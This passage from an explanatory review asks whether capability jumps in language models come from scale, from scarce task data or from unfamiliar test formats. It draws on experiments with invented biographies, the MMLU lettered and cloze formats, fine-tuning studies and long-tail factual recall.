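| 1,280,000 | 1 token in 6.4 million | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1 in 4.0 million | 1.2% |
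| 720,000 | 1 in 3.6 million | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 1 in 3.2 million | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 23.5% |

Cutting the number of people from 800,000 to 720,000 raised each person's frequency from one token in 4.0 million to one in 3.6 million, and accuracy rose from about 1% to 40%. (The scores appear to be out of all 1.28 million people, so a model trained on a quarter of them could get about 25% at most.) In the earlier runs with all 1.28 million people, a 30% share gave each person one token in 4.3 million and failed, while a 40% share gave one in 3.2 million and succeeded. Both ways of changing the frequency put the threshold in the same place, which is hard to explain unless frequency is the cause.

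A similar method worked on text about real people. The researchers took short Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people and added compressed versions that listed only name, birth date and occupation, keeping the combined share of the training data at 10%. The model learned four times as many birth dates when the additions roughly doubled the frequency of each fact, and about 20 times as many when they tripled it.

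### Why a model with room to spare leaves facts out

The small models had enough capacity to store the invented biographies, but training used it for something else. Gu and colleagues cite earlier measurements suggesting that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Each biography contains about 46 bits, based on the number of possible dates, cities, universities, majors and employers. All 320,000 biographies would therefore need about 7 million parameters, a tenth of the 70-million-parameter model.

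The theory that Gu and colleagues propose treats a fully trained model as having a fixed capacity of M bits, used in whatever way makes the average loss lowest. Suppose first that the training data consists only of facts, each with the same frequency p, and that together they contain H bits. The lowest possible loss is then

F(M) = C + p × max(H − M, 0)

where C is the loss that remains when the model has stored everything. Each additional bit of capacity reduces the loss by p until the facts run out. The line is straight, so in a model trained on nothing but facts, knowledge should grow steadily with size and there should be no jump.

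Let the facts make up a share r of the data and web text the rest. A bit of capacity used for facts reduces the overall loss by r × p. A bit used for web text reduces it by (1 − r) × |F₂′(M)|, where F₂(M) is the lowest loss on web text that a model of capacity M can reach and |F₂′(M)| is how fast that loss falls as M grows. As capacity grows, the reduction per bit stays the same for facts but shrinks for web text, because a model first learns common words and grammar and later makes ever finer improvements.

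Gu and colleagues compare this to the knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag of limited size with the goods that are worth most for the space they take. For a small model, even the last bit spent on web text is worth more than a bit of biography:

r × p < (1 − r) × |F₂′(M)|

The best choice is then to store no biographies. As the model grows, using another bit of capacity for web text becomes less useful, until at some size it is only as useful as using that bit for biographies. Beyond that size, all the extra capacity goes to biographies until the model has stored every one. If the biographies need only a small share of the model's total capacity, this happens over a narrow range of sizes and looks like a jump.

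The same reasoning gives the critical frequency. Loss on web text falls roughly as a power law, F₂(M) = C₂ + A × M^−α, so the value of one more bit is αA × M^−(α+1). A single fact's share of the whole dataset is f = r × p. Setting the two values equal, and treating 1 − r as constant, gives

f_critical ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Since α is positive, doubling the size of a model more than halves the frequency it needs.

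To test the formula, the researchers divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies and made them 1% of the training data. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. This threshold fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152. The formula predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on α = 0.283 from their measurements of loss on web text. That is fairly close for a theory that leaves out how training proceeds. The theory assumes that training finds the best possible use of capacity and that the facts and the web text share no information, neither of which is strictly true of real models.

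Evidence from ordinary models is less precise. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families on about 14,000 factual questions, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often each fact appears in training text. Larger models could answer questions about more obscure subjects, again roughly along a power law, but the slope varied between families. The researchers used the trend to estimate GPT-4's size from the questions it could answer and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. Forecasts based on this trend would have the same kind of uncertainty.

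### A worked example

Suppose that a model with 1 billion parameters can just learn a fact that makes up one token in a million of its training data. With the fitted exponent, the critical frequency for a model with M parameters is

f_critical = 10⁻⁶ × (M / 10⁹)^−1.152

| Parameters | Critical frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 token in 1 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 10 billion | 1 in 14 million |
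| 30 billion | 1 in 50 million |
| 100 billion | 1 in 200 million |

The models with 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters fail to learn a fact that makes up one in 50 million training tokens, and the fourth model barely learns it. Anyone who had tested only the first three would have seen no progress.

The developer of the 1-billion-parameter model could instead add training data about the fact. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, the fact accounts for 20,000 tokens. Raising its share to one in a million takes another 980,000 tokens, about a millionth of the dataset. Making the model 30 times larger and training it on the same data would take 30 times the compute. For a single fact or procedure, adding data therefore takes far less compute than adding parameters. The advantage shrinks when a test depends on thousands of separate facts, because each of them needs its own increase.

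The result depends strongly on the exponent. With the theoretical value of 1.283, a model would need about 21 billion parameters to learn the fact. In Gu and colleagues' tables, the threshold is near one token in 1.2 million for the model with 70 million parameters and one in 3.8 million for the model with 410 million. A crude comparison of the two suggests an exponent of only about two-thirds, which would raise the required size to around 350 billion parameters. The larger model was trained on each biography fewer times, which may have made its threshold look worse than it was. Even so, the three estimates are too far apart for the formula to date a jump in a real model, though it can show the direction of each change's effect.

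### Why "data rather than scale" is too simple

In the experiments, both model scale and training data caused jumps. Enlarging the model in the biography runs produced a jump with the data mix fixed, and so did enriching the mix with the model fixed. At least for facts, model size and frequency in the training data trade off against each other. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in 16 publicly available models, whose accuracy in recalling scholarly references depended on a weighted sum of the logarithms of model size and topic frequency.

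Counting exposures is not enough either. Below the critical frequency, repeating the same mix adds biographies and web text in the same proportion, so the competition between them does not change. This may be why the smaller models that Du and colleagues trained gained no advantage from their extra exposures over larger models with the same loss.

The competing data matters as much as the rare data. According to the theory, a model has a threshold for learning biographies only when it also trains on other text, where the same capacity reduces loss more. Two developers could therefore include the same number of chemistry documents and get different results, depending on what else they trained on.

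Huang and colleagues propose a different mechanism, forgetting during training, that leads to much the same trade-off. When a small model is trained on an example of a rare task, its parameters shift slightly in the right direction, but updates from common text overwrite that shift before the next example comes along. A larger model can learn the common material well enough that updates from it become weak, so what the model has learned about the rare task accumulates.

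If forgetting is the problem, the spacing of examples should matter as well as their frequency. Huang and colleagues tested this by supplying the same total number of examples either one per batch of training text or in larger groups up to 100 batches apart. The wider the gaps, the worse the models learned the task. The researchers also measured whether updates from ordinary text disturbed the neurons used for the task. These updates often did so in a model with 20 million parameters but caused almost no interference in one with a billion. Gu and colleagues' theory does not account for spacing, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues say their own account is also incomplete, and they regard it as complementary to explanations based on what a model can represent or how efficiently it learns.

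Scarce data may also fail to explain jumps on tasks that combine several skills. Arora and Goyal, in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), consider a model that has learned 10,000 separate skills. There are about 10³² ways to choose eight of them in order, far more than any dataset could contain. In their theory, larger models still become competent at most of these combinations, starting with those made of common skills. If that is right, a model can learn a task that is almost absent from its training text, provided the component skills are common. A jump on such a task would be due to scale, and adding a few examples of the component skills would do little to make it happen sooner.

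### Four predictions

The scarce-data view makes four predictions that distinguish it from its rivals, especially the scale view. The metric view is harder to test this way because it concerns how to score an ability and could be true whatever caused the ability to appear.

**If scarce data explains the jumps, adding task data should move them to smaller models.** On a strict reading of the loss account, a small addition should leave the jump where it was. The experiments with biographies support the scarce-data view, and so does the Qwen experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which more exam questions in the mix meant more successful runs. Because success varied between runs in the Qwen experiment, a proper test needs several seeds at each setting. Otherwise, a lucky run could be mistaken for an effect of the added data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test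 Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that developers increasingly use knowledge of the tests when they choose training data. When models from different developers are compared, a difference in data may therefore look like an effect of scale.

**Models should need larger scale to learn rarer items than common ones of equal difficulty.** Difficulty must be equal because rare subjects, such as college chemistry, are often hard as well. Huang and colleagues kept it equal by inserting an identical comparison task at frequencies from about a thousand examples per batch to one in every ten batches, and found that only larger models learned rare tasks. Within a single training run, frequency is a less reliable guide to when a model will learn an item. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that learning time should be inversely proportional to frequency under plain gradient descent,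 the simplest training method. Adaptive methods, which rescale the size of each update, can speed up the learning of rare skills and so narrow the gaps in learning time.

**Removing the data should prevent the ability at any size.** If size alone were enough, a sufficiently large model should acquire the ability anyway. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) discusses a simplified model that learns a skill only if its training set contains at least one example of the skill and it has enough capacity to learn it. The prediction is almost trivial for an arbitrary fact, such as an invented person's birthday. It could fail for skills, because a large model might assemble the missing skill from others that remain in the data. Confirming that the removal was complete is also difficult, for the reason Rogers and Luccioni give. Experiments that filter dangerous subjects out of pretraining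 data come closest to testing the prediction.

**If scarce data caused the jump, a little fine-tuning should give the ability to a model that lacks it.** Fine-tuning can raise an item's share from one token in millions to nearly all of the data, which removes the competition from other data that kept the model from learning it. If the model were too small, it should stay near chance even after fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that many jumps largely disappear once every model gets the same fine-tuning on task data, including some jumps that the choice of metric could not explain. The amount of fine-tuning matters because a few hundred examples can teach a model to answer with a letter but cannot supply thousands of missing facts. If the dataset is very large, success reveals little about what the model had already learned, since the fine-tuning could have taught the ability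 from scratch.

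## Whether an unfamiliar test format hides abilities that models already have

If the small models that failed MMLU lacked only the ability to answer with a letter, they knew more than their scores showed. Researchers can check this by asking the same questions in another format, or by training a model on the multiple-choice format while teaching it as little else as possible.

### Choosing an answer and binding it to a letter

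There are two common ways to put a multiple-choice question to a language model. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question without the options, and the model's answer is the option whose full text it gives the highest probability. In the lettered format, which MMLU uses, the prompt includes the options, and the model's answer is the one whose letter it gives the highest probability. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, pointed out that the lettered format also requires the model to connect its chosen option to the right letter, an ability they called multiple-choice symbol binding.

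A model that can do this should pick the same option whatever order the options come in. GPT-3 often didn't. On one question, it answered A when A was pizza and again when A was French beans. Robinson and colleagues measured this on 100 science questions from a test called OpenBookQA, giving the model each question with its options in all 24 possible orders. The score is the share of orders in which the model picked the option it chose most often. A model that always says A gets 25%, because each option is in first place a quarter of the time.

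GPT-2 scored close to 25%. The largest GPT-3 did better, but only about half as well as Codex and the largest InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on code and on following instructions. The difference also showed in accuracy:

| Test | Scoring | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | Best cloze method | 57.4% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | Letters | 41.4% | 77.4% | 83.0% |
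| StoryCloze (story endings) | Best cloze method | 76.4% | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | Letters | 70.8% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| RACE-m (reading) | Best cloze method | 57.2% | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| RACE-m (reading) | Letters | 50.2% | 89.6% | 89.2% |

On OpenBookQA, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by one point with cloze scoring and by 36 points when the models chose a lettered option. Fine-tuning apparently taught it little science but a lot about using lettered options. GPT-3, whose MMLU scores started the discussion, did worse with lettered options than with cloze scoring on all three tests, so its 43.9% on MMLU may well understate what it knew.

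The source of the skill is less clear. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code helps, because programs often refer to items by a label or a position in a list. But CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on code, was hardly better than GPT-2. A smaller InstructGPT model also stayed near 25%, which suggests that size matters as well as practice.

### How models carry out the two steps

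*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses a task that requires almost no knowledge. The researchers told each model that corn is yellow, then asked what colour corn is and gave four lettered options. Every model they tested could name the colour correctly when there were no letters, so any failure had to come from the lettered format. They ran the task on copies of Olmo 7B, an open model, saved at different points in pretraining. Accuracy rose from near chance at 80,000 training steps to near 100% at 100,000, even though some of these copies still did poorly on harder tests. The model therefore learned the format abruptly, and separately from the knowledge that other tests require.

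Researchers tested where in a model the answer letter is decided. They ran the model on two versions of a question, with the correct option at A in the first and at B in the second. They then copied the model's internal state at the end of the prompt from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 7B, copying the state at layer 24 of 32 was enough to change the answer from A to B, and a single attention head was responsible. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the model's middle layers still favoured A, B, C or D. The model switched to the labels in the prompt only at layer 29.

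Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked at earlier points in the prompt. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal state, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Right after the last option, before the word "Answer", a probe could already predict which option the model would choose. Shuffling the letters while leaving the options in place showed that this early signal encoded the option's position in the list rather than its letter. Probes could read the letter only in later layers, at the end of the prompt.

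A model could therefore pick the right option and still give the wrong letter. But the evidence that models choose an option before a letter comes from two fairly small models and one prompt template, and a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. When Wong and colleagues copied the signal for the chosen option from one run to another, it strongly affected the answer only at the last token before the letter. Neither study shows that the models that failed MMLU in 2020 had chosen the right options but given the wrong letters. Showing that would require comparing many models with and without practice.

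### Why newer models led at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made this comparison on 56 base models (models without fine-tuning) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They studied what they call "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of a test when deciding how to train. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer data to the pretraining text, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark results. This differs from cheating because the test questions need not appear in the training data.

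Developers' reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so the researchers compared models from before and after November 2023. They fitted this formula to the scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, the set of math word problems:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. The emergence point, c_e, is on the same logarithmic scale as compute. Below it, the first term is zero, so an older model should do no better than guessing. Above it, accuracy rises linearly with slope α. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones (it is not the parameter count here), so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. ε is random noise.

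The newer models led the older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data for three passes. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning (200 million tokens). Afterwards the lead was small and not statistically significant on either test. Many of the older models had started at chance and made double-digit gains, while the newer ones gained comparatively little.

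A more detailed regression estimated the remaining lead at −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and at 0.0 points on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The MMLU estimate is fairly precise, but the GSM8K estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real lead of several points.

The researchers also reproduced the newer models' lead artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models for one pass. These copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had, and the lead disappeared after further fine-tuning of both groups. They also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones by compute and test score. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. After the older models were trained on 64,000 examples, its accuracy fell to 52% and 53%, close to guessing.

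The Pythia family shows how much a test can understate a model's abilities. Its training text probably contained little that resembled MMLU, and every Pythia model, up to 12 billion parameters, scored at chance, so the larger models seemed no better than the smaller ones. After fine-tuning, Pythia's scores rose with compute in much the same way as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining data included instruction data, had looked far better before fine-tuning.

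### How far practice moves the MMLU jump

To see how fine-tuning changed the jump, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested only the older models, repeatedly during fine-tuning. At the start, the emergence point on MMLU, the compute at which scores rise above chance, was around 10²² FLOP, about the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 64,000 examples, it was around 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about the compute used to train the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Fine-tuning had lowered the emergence point by a factor of about 17.

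At the dataset's average length of 300 tokens, 64,000 examples contain about 19 million tokens. Each Pythia model was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, more than 15,000 times as many.

Scores also became easier to extrapolate. Before fine-tuning, a straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models (R² = 0.63). After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, it explained 95%. A forecaster with scores from only the smaller models could then have made a reasonable guess about the larger ones.

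The choice of metric does not explain the original jump. The researchers replaced accuracy with the Brier score, a continuous measure that adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. On a four-option question, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, and one that gives the right option 40% and the others 20% each scores 0.48. The Brier score should have shown gradual progress of this kind, but it still improved sharply between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP.

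### The same questions in another format

Rewriting a test can isolate the effect of its format, which fine-tuning can't do because it also changes the model. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used cloze scoring for MMLU, the newer models' lead was small and not statistically significant, and scores rose more smoothly with compute. They concluded that the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

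They also made the opposite change to two tests that usually use cloze scoring: ARC Challenge (grade-school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). In their usual form, neither test showed a jump or a significant lead for newer models. With lettered options in the style of MMLU, both showed a jump between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, and newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Because the questions and options were the same, the jump had to come from the format. Memorised test questions would also be a poor explanation of the lead, since they should have helped in both formats.

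This is the best evidence that an unfamiliar format can produce a capability jump by itself. The jumps in the rewritten tests also remained when scored with the Brier score.

Cloze scoring can also underestimate knowledge, because it can penalise a correct answer for unusual phrasing and does not let the model compare the options. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, cites scores for Llama 3 8B on ARC Challenge of 78.6% with letters and 60.2% with cloze scoring. A cloze test could therefore hide a difference in knowledge between two strong models. The lettered format instead concealed some of what weak models knew. The eight weakest models in the same study scored near chance on the lettered version of ARC Challenge but above chance with cloze scoring. *OLMES* recommends giving both versions and reporting the better score. *No Second Run* (2026) also takes a model's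 best score across several test protocols, because any single one may underestimate the model's ability.

### When each format becomes usable during training

If test formats hide knowledge, the same fact should become available at different points in training in different formats. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tracked 230 facts, such as capital cities and musicians' instruments, through the training of OLMo-3-7B. They tested each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format, and counted a format as usable once the model could reliably retrieve at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

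| Format | Example | Usable from |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | "The capital city of France is" | 70,000 steps |
| Fill in the blank | The same sentence with a gap to fill | 70,000 steps |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 85,000 steps |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four numbered options | 99,000 steps |
| Negated multiple choice | Which of two cities is *not* the capital | 868,000 steps |
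| True or false | Whether a statement about the capital is true | The long-context stage, after the main part of pretraining |

True-or-false questions alone would have revealed almost no usable knowledge in this 2025 model throughout the main pretraining stage, although it could name capitals early on. Ordinary multiple choice, with lettered or numbered options, hid the model's knowledge only briefly. It became usable one saved copy after open questions did, and the copies were about 14,000 steps apart. The experiment did not vary the training data, so it cannot show whether the formats that became usable late were rare in that data or simply harder. True-or-false questions may be harder because judging whether a statement is true requires a different operation from completing it.

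The study also suggests that an unfamiliar format is not the only obstacle, because models often failed to retrieve a fact in a format they could already handle, even when they could retrieve it in another. Elhelo and colleagues checked 1,031 combinations of a fact and a format, and in 48% of them the fact became available late or never. The figure was 50% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Facts were available on time in 72% of cases when the second format was multiple choice, but in only 32% when it was sentence completion. Teaching a model to answer multiple-choice questions should therefore uncover most, but not all, of the facts it can already retrieve in other formats.

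One reason may be that models store facts partly by format. In a related model, OLMo-2-7B, the researchers looked for small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. For facts about countries' official languages, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on that fact by between 29% and 89% in that format, but by at most 8% in other formats. Fine-tuning on a format may therefore do more than expose an existing ability, since the model may have to learn a new way to retrieve each fact.

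### Whether fine-tuning reveals knowledge or teaches it

There are good reasons to doubt that the 64,000 fine-tuning examples taught the models the material in MMLU. If they had, equal fine-tuning could still close the gap between old and new models, but the fall in the emergence point would be much weaker evidence that the models already had the ability. According to Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, the MMLU training set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, whereas the test is about general knowledge. Practice in finding answers in a passage should teach a model little law or chemistry. Fine-tuning on the same training set also removed the newer models' lead on the lettered version of HellaSwag. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that the practice data needs to resemble the task but not the particular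 questions. A more direct check would be to give the fine-tuned models a cloze version of MMLU, since newly learned facts should raise that score as well.

Wang and Heckel trained models in a way that supplies almost no content. A model first trains on a single question with its answer. It then generates 32 answers to each test question and is rewarded for those that match the most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On mathematics tests, versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model. After this procedure, the gap nearly disappeared. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. It can hardly have learned that much mathematics from one question and answer. Rewarding consistent answers might still improve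 a model's reasoning as well as its familiarity with the test, so the result does not fully separate the two. Models fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept their lead, which shows that some fine-tuning had also taught real ability.

Fine-tuning did not close the gap between older and newer models on every test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks. Newer models had led on all five before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the lead disappeared on GPQA and MuSR, and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, it shrank by 40% and was no longer statistically significant. But it fell by only 19% on MMLU Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and by 33% on the most difficult MATH problems, and remained significant on both. The researchers think the practice data matched these tests poorly. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, and the models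 had practised mostly with four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, the remaining lead dropped from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. That supports their explanation for about a third of the remaining lead. The other 1.6 points could be noise, or newer models could know more.

An emergence point also remained after fine-tuning, at around 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By the six-times rule, the Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters fall below it. They may have known too little to do well in any format, or they may have been too small to learn the format from 64,000 examples. The smallest UnifiedQA model, which had far more practice with questions, did score above chance, though with a more lenient scoring method. The location of the emergence point is uncertain because the formula assumes that there is a bend and then estimates where it is. A straight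 line explains 95% of the variation, so adding a bend can improve the fit only slightly. The seed experiment on MMLU suggests that random variation between training runs could also shift the point.

None of these experiments counted the lettered questions in the original pretraining data, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat the amount of earlier practice as unobservable. They showed that with more practice, the jump appears in smaller models, as the scarce-data view predicts. The claim that a shortage of such practice caused the jump in GPT-3 is still an inference, and the shortage may have affected some model families more than others.

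GSM8K is the clearest case that question format cannot explain. A model has to work out a number in several steps rather than choose among lettered answers. The emergence point on GSM8K still fell as models trained on mathematical examples, and scores moved closer to a straight line. This is consistent with the account of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, because they count mathematical reasoning as part of a test task, along with question format. But 200 million tokens of worked mathematics could teach a model new solution methods. The GSM8K result is therefore evidence that task data can replace compute, but much weaker evidence that the smaller models already had the ability.

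## Whether facts and skills appear once they are frequent enough in the data

A model may fail a question because the format is unfamiliar or because it never learned the answer. If the scarce-data view is right, models will not know what their training text rarely mentions. This is easiest to check for facts, because researchers can search a training corpus for the names involved.

### Counting the documents behind each fact

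Most later work starts from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023). *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* estimated how many training documents support the answer to each question in two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Software that recognises names under different spellings processed 2.1 terabytes of text in about three weeks.

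The number of documents containing both names is a rough measure of how many help answer the question. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no use. Counting documents by only one of the two names worked less well, and did not predict accuracy for questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents.

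BLOOM is a family of open models whose training text is public. The largest, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when the training text contained around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. Accuracy also increased with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as the one with 560 million parameters.

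Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about obscure things are simply harder by looking at how well people answered the Natural Questions items with the source text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models given the right paragraph. This rules out the explanation that the rare questions were harder to understand, but it did not test how hard the answers are to remember.

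They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages, and picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of relevant-document counts. They then deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had had few, most of which the original model got wrong anyway. The new model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but a shorter run alone would be unlikely to lower accuracy so much on exactly these questions. The experiment shows that the documents caused the model to know the answers, but not how many documents it needs to learn a fact, because the researchers deleted all of them.

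### How the forecast about rare facts has fared

Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM models' accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). They extended this trend to human-level accuracy and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. Both figures require extrapolating far beyond the largest BLOOM model, which had fewer than 2 × 10¹¹ parameters.

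The claim that rare facts need large models has held up well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to a model's score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, with an estimated gain of 0.13 points a month that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small models have caught up quickly with older, larger ones. Better training methods seem to have reduced the model size needed for reasoning, but not the size needed to recall facts.

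Smith and colleagues found a similar gap between common and rare topics when they asked models for scholarly references. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million publications. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32 publications. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, though their published coefficients give a figure closer to 33 trillion. Even 50 trillion is a small fraction of the lower figure from 2023.

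In Smith and colleagues' formula, increasing a model's parameters tenfold raises its score as much as increasing the number of publications on the topic 1,650-fold. This seems to count against the idea that extra data is an easy substitute for size. But new papers mostly add new facts, as the researchers point out, so the number of publications is a poor guide to how often any one fact appears in a model's training text. The researchers also had no access to that text.

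Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, question whether large models lack rare facts. They tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article, and as recalled if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they didn't write out any reasoning first.

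Rarity mostly affected recall in Gemini 3 Pro. The model had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 85% from the popular pages and 63% from the obscure ones. Letting it reason before answering cut this gap from 21 points to 12.5. For smaller models, storage was the main problem. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. The passage preceding a fact might sometimes help a model guess it, although the researchers chose facts they judged hard to guess. Wikipedia also leaves out most truly obscure things.

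*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) also suggests that frontier models rarely fail completely when asked about obscure facts. It uses 1,094 questions about such facts, for which sources give differing accounts. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer to more than 97% of the questions. Models were much less likely to give all the documented answers. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so 5% of the time on average, and the best model with more than a trillion parameters did so 52% of the time.

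So the figures of 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ parameters now look far too high, at least for facts like those in Wikipedia. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 stores about as many facts as an open model with 5 trillion parameters would, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. But none of these studies repeated the original BLOOM test, and the line may have been right for models trained on BLOOM's text. When Kandpal and colleagues wrote, the largest models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. The OLMo 2 models later trained on 4 to 5 trillion, which would multiply their exposure to most rare facts.

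It is less clear whether a trained model can catch up on rare facts later. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, continued training three models on updated Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. They report that the models learned little about the rarely mentioned ones and soon forgot it. But they counted a person or place as learned only once the model's average score on ten questions reached 60%. The average scores suggest a smaller difference in learning between the rare and common groups. At the best point in training, OLMo 7B had gained 9 points on the rare group and 7 on the common one, and the two groups also gained about equally in the other two models. The rare group started much lower, so fewer of its members could reach 60%, which is the threshold effect that Schaeffer and colleagues warned about.

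### Learning to compare two countries

For skills, the closest thing to a controlled test is *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, by Chan, Huang and colleagues. Models answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Doing this properly requires retrieving both areas and comparing them, but a model can get some answers right by naming the country that appears more often in the training text, or by always naming the country in the same position, first or second. The first shortcut often works because large countries tend to be mentioned more, but it fails here because France has three times as many mentions as Brazil and a fifteenth of the area.

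The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch, making two passes over about a billion tokens of text. Models of this size never learned to compare countries by area from ordinary text alone, so the researchers replaced a small share of it with sentences that correctly compared two countries. For each saved copy of a model, they fitted a statistical model that predicted its answers from how often each country had appeared in its training text by then, the order of the countries in the question, and their true areas. They then removed one predictor at a time. The more accuracy the statistical model lost, the more the language model's answers depended on that factor.

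| Share of task data | Tokens of task data per pass | Reliance on position | Correct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Lasts until the end | Never appears |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | Lasts until the end | Never appears |
| 0.1% | 1 million | Lasts a short time | Appears at about step 2,500 of 7,560 |
| 1% | 10 million | Never takes over | Appears within the first 1,000 steps |

All four kinds of model at first tended to choose the more familiar country. This tendency peaked around step 200 and had faded by step 1,000, whatever the share of task data. Most models then chose based on position. Only the models with at least 0.1% task data went on to use the actual areas. Each setting had three random seeds, so a single lucky run can't explain the pattern.

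The familiarity phase arose because ordinary text mentions some countries far more often than others. China appears 441 million times in the OLMo 2 training text and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. When the researchers selected text that mentioned every country about equally often, the phase became much weaker and the correct method appeared sooner. They acknowledge that this selection can also change the text's subject matter, for example by cutting passages about United States politics.

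The result fits a critical frequency between 0.01% and 0.1%, but the experiment doesn't show whether the share of comparisons or their number mattered. The total amount of text was fixed, so a larger share also meant more examples. If a sentence takes about 20 tokens, each pass through the data included roughly 5,000 comparisons at the lower share and 50,000 at the higher one. Another reason for caution is that the sentences had exactly the same wording as the test, so they taught the format, the relative sizes of the countries and the skill of comparing all at once.

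### The same phases in OLMo 2

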